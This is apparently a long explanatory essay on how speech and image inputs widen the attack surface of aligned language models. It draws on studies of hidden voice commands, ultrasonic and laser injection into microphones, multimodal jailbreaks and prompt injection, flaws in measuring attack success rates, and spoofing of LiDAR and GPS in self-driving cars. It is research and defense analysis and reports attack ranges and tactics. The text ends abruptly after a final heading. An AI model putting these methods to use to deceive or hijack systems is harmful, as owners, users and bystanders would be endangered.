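# How Each Added Perceptual Modality Widens the Attack Surface of Aligned Models

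## How do images and sound reach a language model, and who might attack through them?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. Chatbots run on such models. Developers train them further to follow the developer's rules, including a rule to refuse harmful requests, and researchers call a model with this training aligned. Many of these models now accept photographs, speech and video as well as text. Each kind of signal that a system takes in or produces is a modality. Each path by which a signal arrives, such as a microphone or an upload button, is a channel.

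A system's attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can influence it, and a model that accepts images and sound has more of these points than one that accepts only text. Security researchers have studied a similar problem for years by attacking and defending the microphones of voice assistants and the cameras, radars and laser range finders of vehicles. How much that experience helps predict attacks on multimodal language models depends partly on how a signal enters the model and who sends it.

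### From a sound wave to a list of numbers

Suppose someone asks a phone, in a worried voice, whether the last train is still running. The microphone records a waveform, which is a long list of amplitudes. A language model can't use that list directly, because it works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it looks up an embedding, a list of often several thousand numbers that represents the token in every later calculation. The waveform therefore has to be converted into tokens or embeddings.

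In a cascade, a speech recognizer transcribes the question and the language model gets the transcript, as if the user had typed it. Tone of voice, such as worry, is lost. In *When Large Language Models Meet Speech*, a survey of the available designs, Yang, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) add that recognition errors carry through to the answer and that every extra step adds delay. They also rank the cascade as the easiest design to interpret. That matters to a defender, because a person or a filter can inspect the transcript before the model processes it.

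An end-to-end model processes sound without first transcribing it. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *The Alignment Curse*, a study of attacks that carry over from text to speech, using the open model Qwen2.5-Omni as an example. Software first converts the waveform into a series of short frames that describe its acoustic features. An encoder, the part of the model that turns sound or images into numbers the language model can process, then maps those frames to embeddings of the same length as those of text tokens. The language model processes the sound embeddings and the embeddings of any typed text as one sequence. Developers typically hold the language model fixed at first and adjust only the encoder, until its output falls in the numerical space that the model already uses for text. They then train both together. Speech encoders produce 50 to 100 frames for each second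 of sound, as Yang and colleagues note, far more than the number of tokens in the matching text, so most designs also compress the sound sequence before it reaches the language model.

Images reach the model in much the same way. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes open models in which a vision encoder summarizes the image and a small projection model converts the summary into token embeddings.

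Another design turns sound into discrete tokens, so the model's vocabulary contains units of sound as well as units of text. Yang and colleagues distinguish semantic tokens, which come from clustering a speech model's internal features and mostly preserve what someone said, from acoustic tokens, which come from audio compression and preserve how it sounded. A model that can output these tokens can speak, which designs built on an encoder alone typically cannot. Developers use the same technique for images.

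It is tempting to treat the cascade and the end-to-end model as opposites. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, tested whether they are. He defines the acoustic surplus of a task as

I(A; Y) − I(T; Y),

where A is the audio, T its transcript, Y the right answer, and I measures how much information one quantity carries about another. For naming the topic of a news item the surplus is close to zero. For detecting sarcasm it should be large. Where the surplus is close to zero, an end-to-end model and a cascade with the same language model inside ought to give the same answers, mistakes included. One of the four speech models that Billa tested, Ultravox, came close to this: when it and its matching cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time. Qwen2-Audio diverged much more. And on recognizing emotion in television dialogue, where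 direct access to the sound should have helped, all three open-weight models did worse than a cascade.

So some of the end-to-end models tested behaved like expensive cascades, though the systems in the test were fairly small and are now older. I would be wary of applying that result to security.

 

Billa used ordinary speech, some of it with background chatter, but an attacker would look for unusual sounds that the two designs handle differently. In an end-to-end model, such a sound still has a direct numerical path to the language model. The cascade is also vulnerable, through its recognizer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, cites an attack that makes a recognizer transcribe a recording as any text the attacker chooses, although the recording sounds almost unchanged.

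### Who attacks, and who gets hurt

Carlini and colleagues showed that altered images could push aligned models into harmful output. They distinguish two types of attacker. A malicious user wants the model to break its developer's rules. A malicious third party targets an honest user whose assistant processes material from strangers, such as incoming email. Most attacks in both fields fit one of these two types.

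| | Who attacks | Who suffers | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Mostly other people, if the user acts on the answer | Every channel open to users |
| Prompt injection | A third party | Usually the user | Only the planted material, such as a web page, a picture or a recording |
| Sensor spoofing | A third party, usually nearby | The device's owner, passengers or bystanders | Only the physical signal that reaches a sensor |

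How much an attacker has to hide depends on their role. A jailbreaker is the only person in the conversation, so it doesn't matter if the image looks like static. A third party may need to keep the user from noticing anything. Researchers often express that constraint as a limit on an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to an input computed to alter a model's output. In the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), the limit is ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where δ is the change and ε is a small maximum size. The limit makes sense for an image planted by a third party, but it often restricts a jailbreaker for no practical reason, so results obtained under it may understate what a malicious user could do.

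Vassilev and colleagues divide "prompt injection" into a direct form, which comes from the user, and an indirect form, which comes from a third party. Carlini and colleagues use the term only for third-party attacks, which is clearer. The underlying weakness is that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Nothing in the sequence of embeddings reliably distinguishes the user's request from a stranger's web page or from words inside a photograph.

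Sensor spoofing exploits a similar gap one step earlier, in hardware. A sensor contains a transducer, a component that converts a physical quantity into an electrical signal. Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, write its output under attack as

S = k · f(S_in + S_fake),

where S_in is the genuine signal, S_fake the attacker's, f the response of the sensor and k a constant. The two signals add up before any electronics can examine them separately, and the system behind the sensor has no means of authenticating the result. Barua and Al Faruque assume an attacker who gets close to the device for a short time, never opens it and sends only a physical signal: sound, light, a magnetic field. A moderate signal can steer the reading. A very strong one saturates the sensor, which then stops responding to the real world at all. Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen (2019), in *A Framework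 for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks*, grade attackers' goals along a similar line, from merely disturbing a reading to injecting a precise waveform.

*SoK* (2026), a review of 20 ways to attack vehicle perception, lists signal spoofers separately from adversarial patches and objects, such as stickers on a traffic sign. With a sticker, the camera records the scene accurately, and the error arises in the software that interprets it. Stickers therefore resemble altered images uploaded to a chatbot more closely than spoofed signals do.

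The parties in sensor spoofing, though, mostly resemble those in prompt injection. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) describes the spoofer as a "malicious third party", nearly the same words that Carlini and colleagues later used. Sensor spoofing has no obvious counterpart to the jailbreaker, who attacks a service he signed up for himself, because car owners seldom want to deceive their own radar.

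### Three ways to widen an attack surface

The claim that a new modality widens the attack surface can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence.

The simplest way a new modality widens the attack surface is by adding an entry point. A microphone picks up whoever is in the room, and an assistant that processes the pictures on a web page is open to input from anyone who can post a picture there. This is true even if the model treats a spoken or pictured request exactly as it would a typed one, so a cascade also adds an entry point. The new entry point matters most for third parties, who may have had no way to reach the model before, and less for users who could already type.

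A new modality can also carry kinds of input that safety training did not cover. Vassilev and colleagues call this general pattern mismatched generalization, where a model can understand an input that lies outside the examples it was trained to refuse. Their examples are text, such as requests in an unusual encoding or a less common language, but a request that arrives as speech or as a picture of words could fall into the same gap. How often this happens has to be measured, and it can vary between models as developers extend their training. The gap also helps malicious users, who may be able to use speech or images to get an answer that the model refuses to give when they type the request.

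Jain and colleagues attribute the added risk of multimodal models both to the processing of each modality and to the way a model merges them. A harmless sentence and a harmless picture may amount to a harmful request once the model combines them, and a check on either part alone would not detect it. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly, from three with two modalities (either alone, or both) to fifteen with four, without counting differences in the order or content of the inputs. Vassilev and colleagues warn that, for this reason, adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks together with the correct responses, may take too many resources to be practical. They also report that an intact channel does not automatically correct a corrupted one, so attacks on a single modality can succeed despite the information in the others.

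### What an attack success rate counts

How much an attack proves depends partly on what the attacker had to know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can calculate which change to an input will have the most effect. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and look at the outputs, like any customer of a commercial service. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model. White-box tests are useful for finding the worst case, and they are somewhat relevant to closed models too, because an attack computed on a model with public parameters sometimes works on another. In part of their study, Chen and colleagues also restrict the attacker to audio input, as with a voice assistant that has no keyboard.

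The published evidence covers some levels of attacker access and some modalities more than others. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, and the rest are in between or mixed. Images or video appear in 58 of the works and audio in only 9. The survey excluded preprints that had not passed peer review, so it probably misses some of the newest work on audio, but conclusions about sound still rest on less evidence than conclusions about images.

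Researchers usually sum up an attack in its success rate, loosely the share of attempts that give the attacker what he wants. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that "attempts" is misleading. What studies generally report is the share of goals, that is, of harmful requests, for which the attack worked, and a study may allow many attempts at each. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

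1 − (1 − p)^K.

If p is 1 percent, the chance of at least one success is about 60 percent after 90 attempts and 98 percent after 392. The figure of 392 comes from a research team that reported success on 89 percent of requests with its own method and 31 percent with a rival method. The team had picked the best of 392 responses for its own method but taken only one response for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested a version of the model Llama 2 with unaltered harmful requests and no jailbreak. They drew 50 responses to each request and found at least one success for 83 percent of the requests.

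An attack's measured success rate depends just as heavily on the judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three models and scored the results in three ways. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded in 96.0 percent of cases according to a judge that only searched for phrases of refusal, but in 2.7 percent according to a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answer was. In 31 of the 50 responses the team reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English, which helps explain the gap because such a response contains no refusal but doesn't help an attacker. The language model was not the strictest judge of every attack, since it scored one of the others at 37 percent and a third judge scored the same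 attack at zero.

Even a judge that is right equally often on two systems can make them look different. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent and the judge is correct 80 percent of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent. The same could happen between modalities. Distorted sound or a noisy image may well produce more confused replies than typed text does, and a careless judge will count some of the confusion as compliance.

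A fair comparison of text with speech therefore needs the same requests, the same number of attempts and a judge whose errors have been checked separately for each modality. Few pairs of studies meet that standard, and Vassilev and colleagues call results in the field "routinely incomparable". Results from chatbots and sensors are even harder to compare, since a vehicle test might count the trials in which the software missed a pedestrian rather than those in which a model produced harmful text.

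## What did attacks on voice assistants show?

Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant carry out spoken commands to place calls, open web pages, order goods and unlock doors. In the assistants that researchers attacked between 2015 and 2020, a speech recognizer transcribed the command and another program matched the transcript to an action. Anyone near the microphone could try to give a command, but an owner who noticed could cancel the action. Attackers could avoid being noticed by using signals that a microphone registers but a person doesn't hear or doesn't recognize as speech.

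### Noise to a person, a command to a phone

Google's assistant often mistook the words "cocaine noodles" for "OK Google", the wake phrase that makes it start accepting commands. *Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) investigated more serious consequences of this difference between human and machine hearing. A recognizer uses only some features of a sound, while people also rely on others. The team garbled recordings to keep little except the features the recognizer needed. Every garbled command they selected worked on a Samsung phone 30 centimeters from the loudspeakers in a fairly quiet room. More than 95 percent of the people paid to transcribe the ordinary "OK Google" got it exactly right, but transcriptions of the garbled version included "cookie coo coo" and "I can't go back".

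Two of the researchers had each listened to about 500 candidates to find commands to test, so the experiment showed that such sounds exist, but not how reliably they work. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) tested reliability under harder conditions, with two phones about three meters from the loudspeakers and recorded background noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall. The table gives the share of commands that the phones recognized and the share of people's transcriptions that captured the meaning.

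| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, garbled | People, normal | People, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Garbling worked very well on the wake phrase but failed on the emergency-call command, which people understood better than the phones did. The team had listened to that recording and wrongly judged it unintelligible, perhaps because they already knew the words.

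An attacker with full knowledge of the recognizer did much better. Carlini and colleagues computed commands for CMU Sphinx, an open-source recognizer, and played one 100 times from half a meter away, with almost no background noise. Sphinx recognized it 82 times. Only one of 377 human transcriptions of such commands captured the meaning. When they placed a garbled phrase between two normal ones, only 24 percent of listeners tried to transcribe it, and the rest apparently took it for noise.

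But people could hear the noise, and an owner might wonder about it. The phones also stopped responding when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 meters away.

### Ultrasound and laser light

Vaidya and colleagues had assumed that a completely inaudible command was infeasible, because recognizers discard frequencies outside the range of speech. Two years later, *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) showed that this filtering happens too late. A microphone's electrical output is not exactly proportional to the sound that reaches it, and this slight distortion means that ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear, can produce a signal at speech frequencies inside the microphone's circuits. The filter then lets that signal through as speech, which makes the attack a form of sensor spoofing.

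Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems, and it worked on nearly all of them, including the navigation system of an Audi. The maximum distance at which it worked ranged from 2 to 175 centimeters and varied widely even among phones running the same assistant. An iPhone 4s carried out commands from 175 centimeters, but an iPhone 6s from only 4. The researchers attributed most of this variation to the microphones and circuits rather than the recognition software. Success also depended on background noise. An Apple Watch recognized "turn on airplane mode" every time in office noise, but only 30 percent of the time in street noise.

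Attacks using light work from much greater distances. Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) found in *Light Commands* that the tiny microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to a flickering laser as if it were sound. All 17 devices they tested were vulnerable, meaning that each recognized every test command three times in a row. With a laser no stronger than a legal laser pointer, they controlled a Google Home speaker and an Amazon Echo Plus from 110 meters, the full length of their corridor. Phones required a stronger beam and a distance of no more than 5 to 10 meters. In a more realistic trial, they aimed from a bell tower and controlled a speaker 75 meters away through a closed double-pane window.

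Ultrasonic attacks had a much shorter range. Sugawara and colleagues put the best result at the time at about 7.6 meters, since raising the power eventually makes the command audible. The laser needed a clear line of sight and careful aim, and its success rate fell abruptly with distance. A Google Home Mini recognized 39 of 40 commands at 20 meters, 27 of 40 at 25 meters and none at 27. The owner might also notice the attack, because the device lights up and replies when it accepts a command. An attacker could make the reply much quieter by first telling the assistant to lower its volume, but had no similar way to hide the lights.

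Other researchers hid commands in songs and ordinary-sounding speech using adversarial perturbations. Listeners hear the sound but have no reason to suspect it. *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) lists five such attacks, with success rates of about 65 to 90 percent at distances of 0.3 to 2 meters. These attacks exploit the recognition software, whereas ultrasound and lasers exploit the microphone, but owners can't rely on their hearing to detect either kind.

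### What a stranger could make the assistant do

The damage a hidden command could do depended on which commands the assistant would carry out without checking who gave them. A hidden "What time is it?" was harmless, but in 2019 assistants would carry out many other commands without that check.

Sugawara and colleagues found that recognition of individual voices was off by default on smart speakers. Even when an owner turned it on, it served mainly to personalize content. Google and Amazon speakers then blocked purchases by unfamiliar voices, presumably because they couldn't identify which account to charge, but an unfamiliar voice could still unlock a door.

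Phones were stricter, but only about the wake phrase. Once a phone had accepted "Hey Siri" or "OK Google" in the owner's voice, anyone could speak the rest of the command. Zhang and colleagues reported this weakness for Siri in 2017. They set up Siri with one synthetic voice and found that 35 of the 89 others they tried could wake it. Sugawara and colleagues set up four phones and tablets with a woman's real voice. Each device accepted at least one of the 18 English voices from an online text-to-speech service as hers.

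Some accessories required a spoken PIN. Alexa allowed three wrong guesses and then required the phone app. Google Assistant let accessory makers set the limit, and one popular smart lock had none, so the researchers' program could try every four-digit code in 36 hours. A garage door opener required no code. The researchers could unlock a Tesla through an unofficial add-on but couldn't start it without the key nearby. They could start a Ford's engine, but it cut out as soon as someone shifted out of park.

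The same injected signal could get an assistant to do anything from telling the time to unlocking a car, and a check unrelated to speech stopped the thief from driving away. The laser hit only one of each speaker's several microphones, but none of the devices made the simple check that their microphones agreed before acting on a command.

### The defenses and how researchers tested them

Asking the owner to confirm a command has the advantage of not depending on how the command arrived. Carlini and colleagues considered a beep or vibration after each command, which an attacker would find hard to mask but people would probably learn to ignore. They also tested spoken puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for computers, but Google's speech recognition perfectly transcribed more than two-thirds of the puzzles of one type and more than half of another. A fixed reply such as "yes" is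 weaker still, since an attacker who can inject a command can also inject the reply. Confirmation on a screen avoids this problem, but it gives up much of the convenience of a voice interface, and many smart speakers have no screen.

Speaker verification does not protect against recordings or imitations of the owner's voice, and imitation has become easier. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) generated commands in the owner's voice from about five seconds of recorded speech. Verifying the entire command, not just the wake phrase, would have stopped the crudest attacks in the 2020 study, but it would not stop a good voice clone.

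Another approach, tested by Carlini and colleagues, is to degrade the audio slightly before recognition. They expected this to affect garbled commands more than normal speech, because garbled commands are barely recognizable to begin with. A light setting cut recognition of garbled commands from 42 to 27 percent and lowered recognition of normal speech by about one percentage point. A heavier setting cut recognition of garbled commands to 7 percent but lowered recognition of normal speech by 14 points, probably too much for everyday use.

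The same team trained a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to tell garbled commands from normal speech. It caught 99.8 percent of garbled commands made by the same method as those in its training data, and wrongly rejected 0.2 percent of normal commands. It caught only 69.3 percent of 51 commands that the researchers computed with full knowledge of the recognizer, even though these were also noise-like speech made for the same purpose.

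Zhang and colleagues reported a perfect score for a detector that looks for the traces ultrasound leaves in a recording. They had 24 recordings of a single phrase in synthetic voices and trained the detector on ten, which left seven attacks and seven normal recordings for the test. A detector that misses a third of all attacks would still catch all seven about 6 percent of the time, so the result shows little more than that the traces exist.

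Such traces also vary from phone to phone. Ning and colleagues recorded the same attack on several phones and applied a well-known detection method from 2018. One of its three measurements differed by 81 percent between devices, and the method classified the attack as a legitimate command on three of the phones. Liu and colleagues point out that the assistant may also have carried out the command before an alarm goes off, and that some systems respond by disabling the microphone, which shuts out the owner too.

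To block ultrasonic commands in hardware, Zhang and colleagues proposed microphones that suppress everything above the range of human hearing, along with a circuit that would detect and subtract an ultrasonic command. They built neither, but they noted that the iPhone 6 Plus already resisted well. They could wake it from 2 centimeters but couldn't get it to recognize a command. These defenses wouldn't stop a laser, which needs a separate hardware fix, and a partial fix may not be enough. When Sugawara and colleagues covered a microphone's chip with opaque resin, the chip stopped responding to the laser, but the microphone's membrane still responded.

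#### SUAD

Liu and colleagues designed a defense to block ultrasonic commands without interrupting normal use. The phone's loudspeaker continuously plays a quiet, high-pitched signal that has almost no effect on normal speech. When an ultrasonic attack arrives, the microphone distortion that would make the hidden command recognizable also mixes in the phone's signal, turning the command into gibberish.

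The team tested the defense against three ultrasonic attacks from a distance of 50 centimeters. One was the 2017 attack, and the other two send vibrations through a tabletop, so objects on the table hardly obstruct them. The defense blocked more than 98 percent of attempts for each attack and remained effective when the team varied the attacks' frequency and timing. Normal spoken commands continued to work.

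The defense depends on the way microphones distort ultrasound, and it is designed to let through ordinary audible sound, including garbled commands and altered songs. The researchers didn't test it against lasers, or report testing it against an attacker who knew about the defense and built a signal to get around it. Children may also be able to hear the protective signal, which is centered on 18 kilohertz. Zhang and colleagues had avoided the range from 18 to 20 kilohertz for that reason.

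A 98 percent block rate also offers limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. Liu and colleagues imagine a small transmitter hidden under a table. If each attempt independently has a 2 percent chance of success, the attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts.

#### MetaGuardian

Ning and colleagues defend against more types of attack with a piece of 3D-printed resin that fits over the microphone and needs no power or software. Small cavities inside it absorb ultrasound. A coiled passage distorts adversarial perturbations by strongly amplifying part of the upper speech range, where they tend to lie. The frequencies that matter most for understanding speech pass through largely intact. The resin is opaque, so it also blocks light.

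They tested the cover on five phones and four smart speakers, against five attacks hidden in audible sound, three ultrasonic attacks and the laser. At the distances where the original studies had reported success, it stopped every audible and ultrasonic attack. At closer range, it stopped more than 97 percent of the audible attacks from 10 centimeters away and more than 93 percent of the ultrasonic attacks from 50 centimeters away. Devices with the cover still recognized all the normal test commands, including those spoken by 20 volunteers.

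The laser test was narrower. The team shone a laser at the cover from five angles and found that no light got through, but they didn't try to inject a command. It's fairly safe to infer that the cover would block a laser attack, but unlike the other results, this one wasn't tested directly.

The paper lists several limitations of this defense. The cover works on fixed frequency bands, so an attacker who switches frequencies might get past it. It doesn't stop electromagnetic interference, which can create a false signal in the wiring without any sound. It is bulky, and it may disable features that rely on ultrasound, such as gesture recognition. It also has to let normal speech through, so a cloned voice at normal volume passes as easily as the owner's.

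### Did vendors change their products?

The companies involved responded to some extent, but there is little public record of it. Sugawara and colleagues informed Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Tesla, Ford, the lock maker August and a major microphone supplier before publishing. According to Android Central's *Hackers can control your Google Home or Amazon Echo*, Google and Amazon said they were reviewing the research, and Apple declined to comment.

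The following year, according to IFSEC Global, Sara Rampazzi, one of the researchers, said that Amazon had updated Alexa to prevent PIN guessing. This is a little puzzling, since her team's paper had already reported that Alexa allowed only three wrong guesses. She added that newer devices had a cover over the microphone, which makes it harder to find and hit with a laser, but that the team didn't know whether their work was the reason. The covers evidently didn't rule out the attack, because the agenda for *Light Commands* (2020), a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, included a demonstration on new smart speakers.

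Indirect evidence suggests that the weakness to ultrasound persists. Liu and colleagues sent commands through a tabletop to six phones, including the Samsung Galaxy S24, released in 2024. Their median success rate in waking the assistant was above 89.8 percent. The attack relies on the same distortion that Zhang and colleagues described in 2017, so seven years of new phones had not removed it.

The response may have been slow partly because there were no known victims. Security Affairs noted that when the laser attack became public, the researchers knew of no use outside a laboratory. This is unsurprising, since an attacker had to get close or find a line of sight, and could gain access only to whatever one household had connected to its speaker.

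### What this predicts for models that listen

A hidden voice command is most like a prompt injection delivered by sound. In both cases the request itself may be harmless, but the wrong person is making it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because "unlock the front door" is a legitimate request from the owner. A filter applied to the transcript wouldn't catch it either. Spoken jailbreaks don't have to be hidden from anyone, so past attacks on voice assistants are a much better guide to prompt injection than to jailbreaks.

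Attacks on voice assistants also suggest that the damage will come from the actions a system can take. The early assistants could take fairly few. A language model that can send email, make payments and operate other software can take many more, and a hidden instruction to it can be any sentence. If the model acts without confirming who spoke, an attack that had little practical use on a smart speaker could become worth carrying out.

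The gap between human and machine hearing should persist, and attackers will probably use it. Carlini and colleagues predicted in 2016 that attackers would keep an advantage for as long as people and machines process speech differently. Replacing the recognizer with an end-to-end model changes the software side of the gap but doesn't close it, because an encoder still responds to features of sound that people don't notice. The hardware side stays the same, because a microphone that turns ultrasound or laser light into speech will do so whatever model receives its signal. Uploaded audio files avoid these microphone attacks, but an altered song also works as a file, probably more reliably than over the air.

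The other prediction is that a filter fitted to one type of signal will miss the next. The classifier from 2016 lost 30 points on an attack closely related to the one it was trained on. Ultrasonic jamming does not stop audible commands, and a cover that blocks sound and light does not block electromagnetic interference. Developers who train a detector on known audio attacks should expect a similar drop when someone invents a new one. They can estimate the drop in advance by leaving an entire type of attack out of the training data and testing the detector on it.

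## What did attacks on vehicle sensors show, and did adding sensors help?

In tests by several teams between 2020 and 2023, extra sensors stopped crude attacks on self-driving cars, but attackers who took account of how the car combined its sensors usually got through. Many researchers had expected the extra sensors to protect the car. Unlike a voice assistant, which relies only on sound, a self-driving car has several kinds of sensor observing the same road, so if an attacker deceives one, the others may still be right.

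### What the sensors measure and how attackers deceive them

| Sensor | What it measures | Main weaknesses | How researchers have deceived it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Color and texture, as a flat image | No direct measure of distance; poor in the dark | Stickers, projected images, laser light, sound that blurs the picture |
| LiDAR | Distance to many points, by day or night | No color; few points on distant objects | False laser returns, oddly shaped or reflective objects |
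| Radar | Distance, direction and speed, even in fog | Coarse detail | Forged radio echoes, reflective tags |
| Satellite positioning | The vehicle's own position | Errors from the atmosphere and from reflected signals | Counterfeit satellite signals |

LiDAR, short for light detection and ranging, fires laser pulses in many directions and times their reflections, as Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. The distance to whatever reflected a pulse is

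d = c · t / 2,

where c is the speed of light and t the time until the reflection returns. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has bounced off something about 30 meters away. Repeated measurements build up a point cloud, a three-dimensional map in which each point has a position and a brightness. Radar does something similar with radio waves, and it also works out an object's speed from the change in their frequency. A satellite receiver, such as one for GPS, calculates its own position from the timing of signals from several satellites.

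GPS is especially vulnerable to spoofing. Xu, Han and colleagues explain in their security review, *SoK*, that GPS signals carry no authentication, so a receiver can lock onto a stronger counterfeit signal. Unlike the laser attacks on smart speakers, GPS spoofing has been used outside the laboratory. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation that counted 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian ships in Russia from 2016 on.

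LiDAR spoofing has so far been confined to research, but it has become much more powerful. Early attacks could add a few hundred false points to a point cloud. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), the strongest published attack can corrupt 99 percent of the points across an 83-degree arc, about 7,000 in all, and can also erase almost every real point across 80 degrees.

An attacker can hide a real person from a car's LiDAR by erasing the points that represent them. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) made false returns displace the genuine ones, and the driving software discarded the false returns because they seemed too close to the sensor to be real. The team hid pedestrians outdoors with the spoofing device up to 10 meters from the LiDAR. They also reported a 92.7 percent success rate at removing 90 percent of an obstacle's points when the car was moving, but only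 at 5 kilometers per hour, about walking pace.

Their LiDAR was a model from 2016. Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, compare nine sensors and find that five of the six newer ones, but none of the three older ones, vary the timing of their pulses unpredictably, which makes a false return harder to place. Researchers have since attacked newer sensors too, so unpredictable timing does not rule out the attack.

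Attacks on radar can create a phantom vehicle, hide a real one or change its apparent speed. Radar is the least studied of the three sensors that detect obstacles, although automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings often depend on it.

### Altered objects and false signals

An attacker can alter an object in the scene, which deceives the software rather than the sensor, or inject a false signal into the sensor. An altered object needs no equipment at the time of the attack, and it can affect every passing car that runs similar software. Xu and colleagues put the cost of a sticker attack below $100 and that of a laser spoofer for LiDAR above $1,000. But the attacker usually has to design the object using detailed knowledge of the detection software, and the design has to keep working as the car approaches and the light changes. Injecting a false signal requires someone to bring a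 device within range and usually to aim it, but the attacker may need to know very little about the software. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues needed no knowledge of the obstacle-detection model because their attack removed the LiDAR points before the model received any data.

The two approaches also call for different defenses. Unpredictable pulse timing can expose a false laser return but not a misshapen cone, which reflects the sensor's own pulses. Authenticated satellite signals would not help against a sticker. Only better software or a second sensor that responds to different properties can catch an altered object.

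### How a car combines its sensors

Sensor fusion combines several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. In early fusion, software combines the raw data, or features computed from it, before deciding which objects are present. In late fusion, separate programs detect objects in the data from each sensor, and a further step then matches up their results. Khan, Islam and Hasan, in the 2026 *SoK*, give a typical matching rule. It accepts a LiDAR detection and a camera detection as the same object if

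IoU(Proj(b_L), b_C) > τ,

where b_L is the three-dimensional box that the LiDAR software draws around an object, b_C is the flat box from the camera software, and Proj projects the LiDAR box onto the camera image. IoU is the area the two flat boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, and τ is a threshold. Projection discards the distance to the object. That is unavoidable, since the camera image has no distance to compare it with, but it becomes important below.

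Many systems fall between early and late fusion. In a cascaded design, for example, the camera software finds a car in the image and the LiDAR software then looks for points only in that direction. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that early fusion can be more accurate because it combines the data more deeply, while late fusion with fixed rules is easier to debug and lets engineers add explicit safety rules. An end-to-end multimodal language model is closer to early fusion, since it never makes a separate decision about each input.

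The same team explained why fusion could be a defense. As long as the attacker leaves at least one sensor alone, some possible fusion algorithm could rely on that sensor to detect or prevent the attack. This is true, but a particular car may not use such an algorithm, and it is unclear how the algorithm would identify which sensor to rely on. Engineers mostly designed fusion to cope with fog, darkness and noise, which don't adapt to the algorithm as an attacker can. Once more than a certain number of sensors are corrupted, no algorithm can recover the truth.

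### Attacks that fusion stopped

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first tested an attack that adds a fake car to the LiDAR data and leaves the camera data alone. This attack had worked well against software that used only LiDAR, especially when the fake car appeared just ahead. Against three of the four fusion algorithms tested, it generally succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, because the camera image showed an empty road where the fake car should have been. These algorithms had no defense designed to stop the attack.

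The exception was an algorithm called EPNET, but nearly 40 percent of its detections were false even without an attack, so its failure was probably due more to its own flaws than to fusion.

Shen and colleagues found a similar benefit for positioning. A self-driving car usually combines satellite positioning with motion sensors and with a LiDAR system that matches the surroundings to a stored map. Of 18 research designs that the team surveyed, 14 did this with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate and corrects it with each new measurement. In one dimension, the correction is

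new estimate = x + K · (z − x), with K = P / (P + R),

where x is the current estimate, z the new measurement, P the uncertainty of the estimate and R the uncertainty of the measurement. If P is one-ninth of R, the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward the measurement. If P is nine times R, it moves nine-tenths of the way. The filter also treats a measurement as an outlier, and may discard it, if (z − x)² / (P + R) exceeds a threshold.

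The team tested the filter in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They searched for the most damaging false GPS signal at each point of a recorded drive. Even then, 71 percent of the attacks moved the estimated position by less than 50 centimeters. Pushing a car off the road takes an error of more than 90 centimeters, and pushing it into oncoming traffic takes about 2.4 meters. A GPS receiver alone would have reported whatever position the attacker chose.

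But a few attacks moved the estimate by more than two meters. They happened when sensor noise and algorithm errors had made the filter's estimate unusually uncertain. This uncertainty gave each false measurement more weight and let it lie further from the current estimate without counting as an outlier. The error then grew exponentially, until the estimate was so far from the truth that the filter rejected correct measurements from other sensors as outliers.

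Shen and colleagues designed an attack to exploit these periods and tested it on recordings of six drives, not on a moving car. When the attack could last two minutes, the best settings for each drive sent the car off the road in at least 97 percent of trials and into the wrong lane in at least 91.3 percent. When the team had to choose the settings in advance, as a real attacker would, the averages were 84.2 and 80.7 percent. Fusion defeated most attacks launched at a random moment, but an attacker who could wait for a weak moment still usually succeeded, so an average over random moments can mislead.

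### False points that fit the picture

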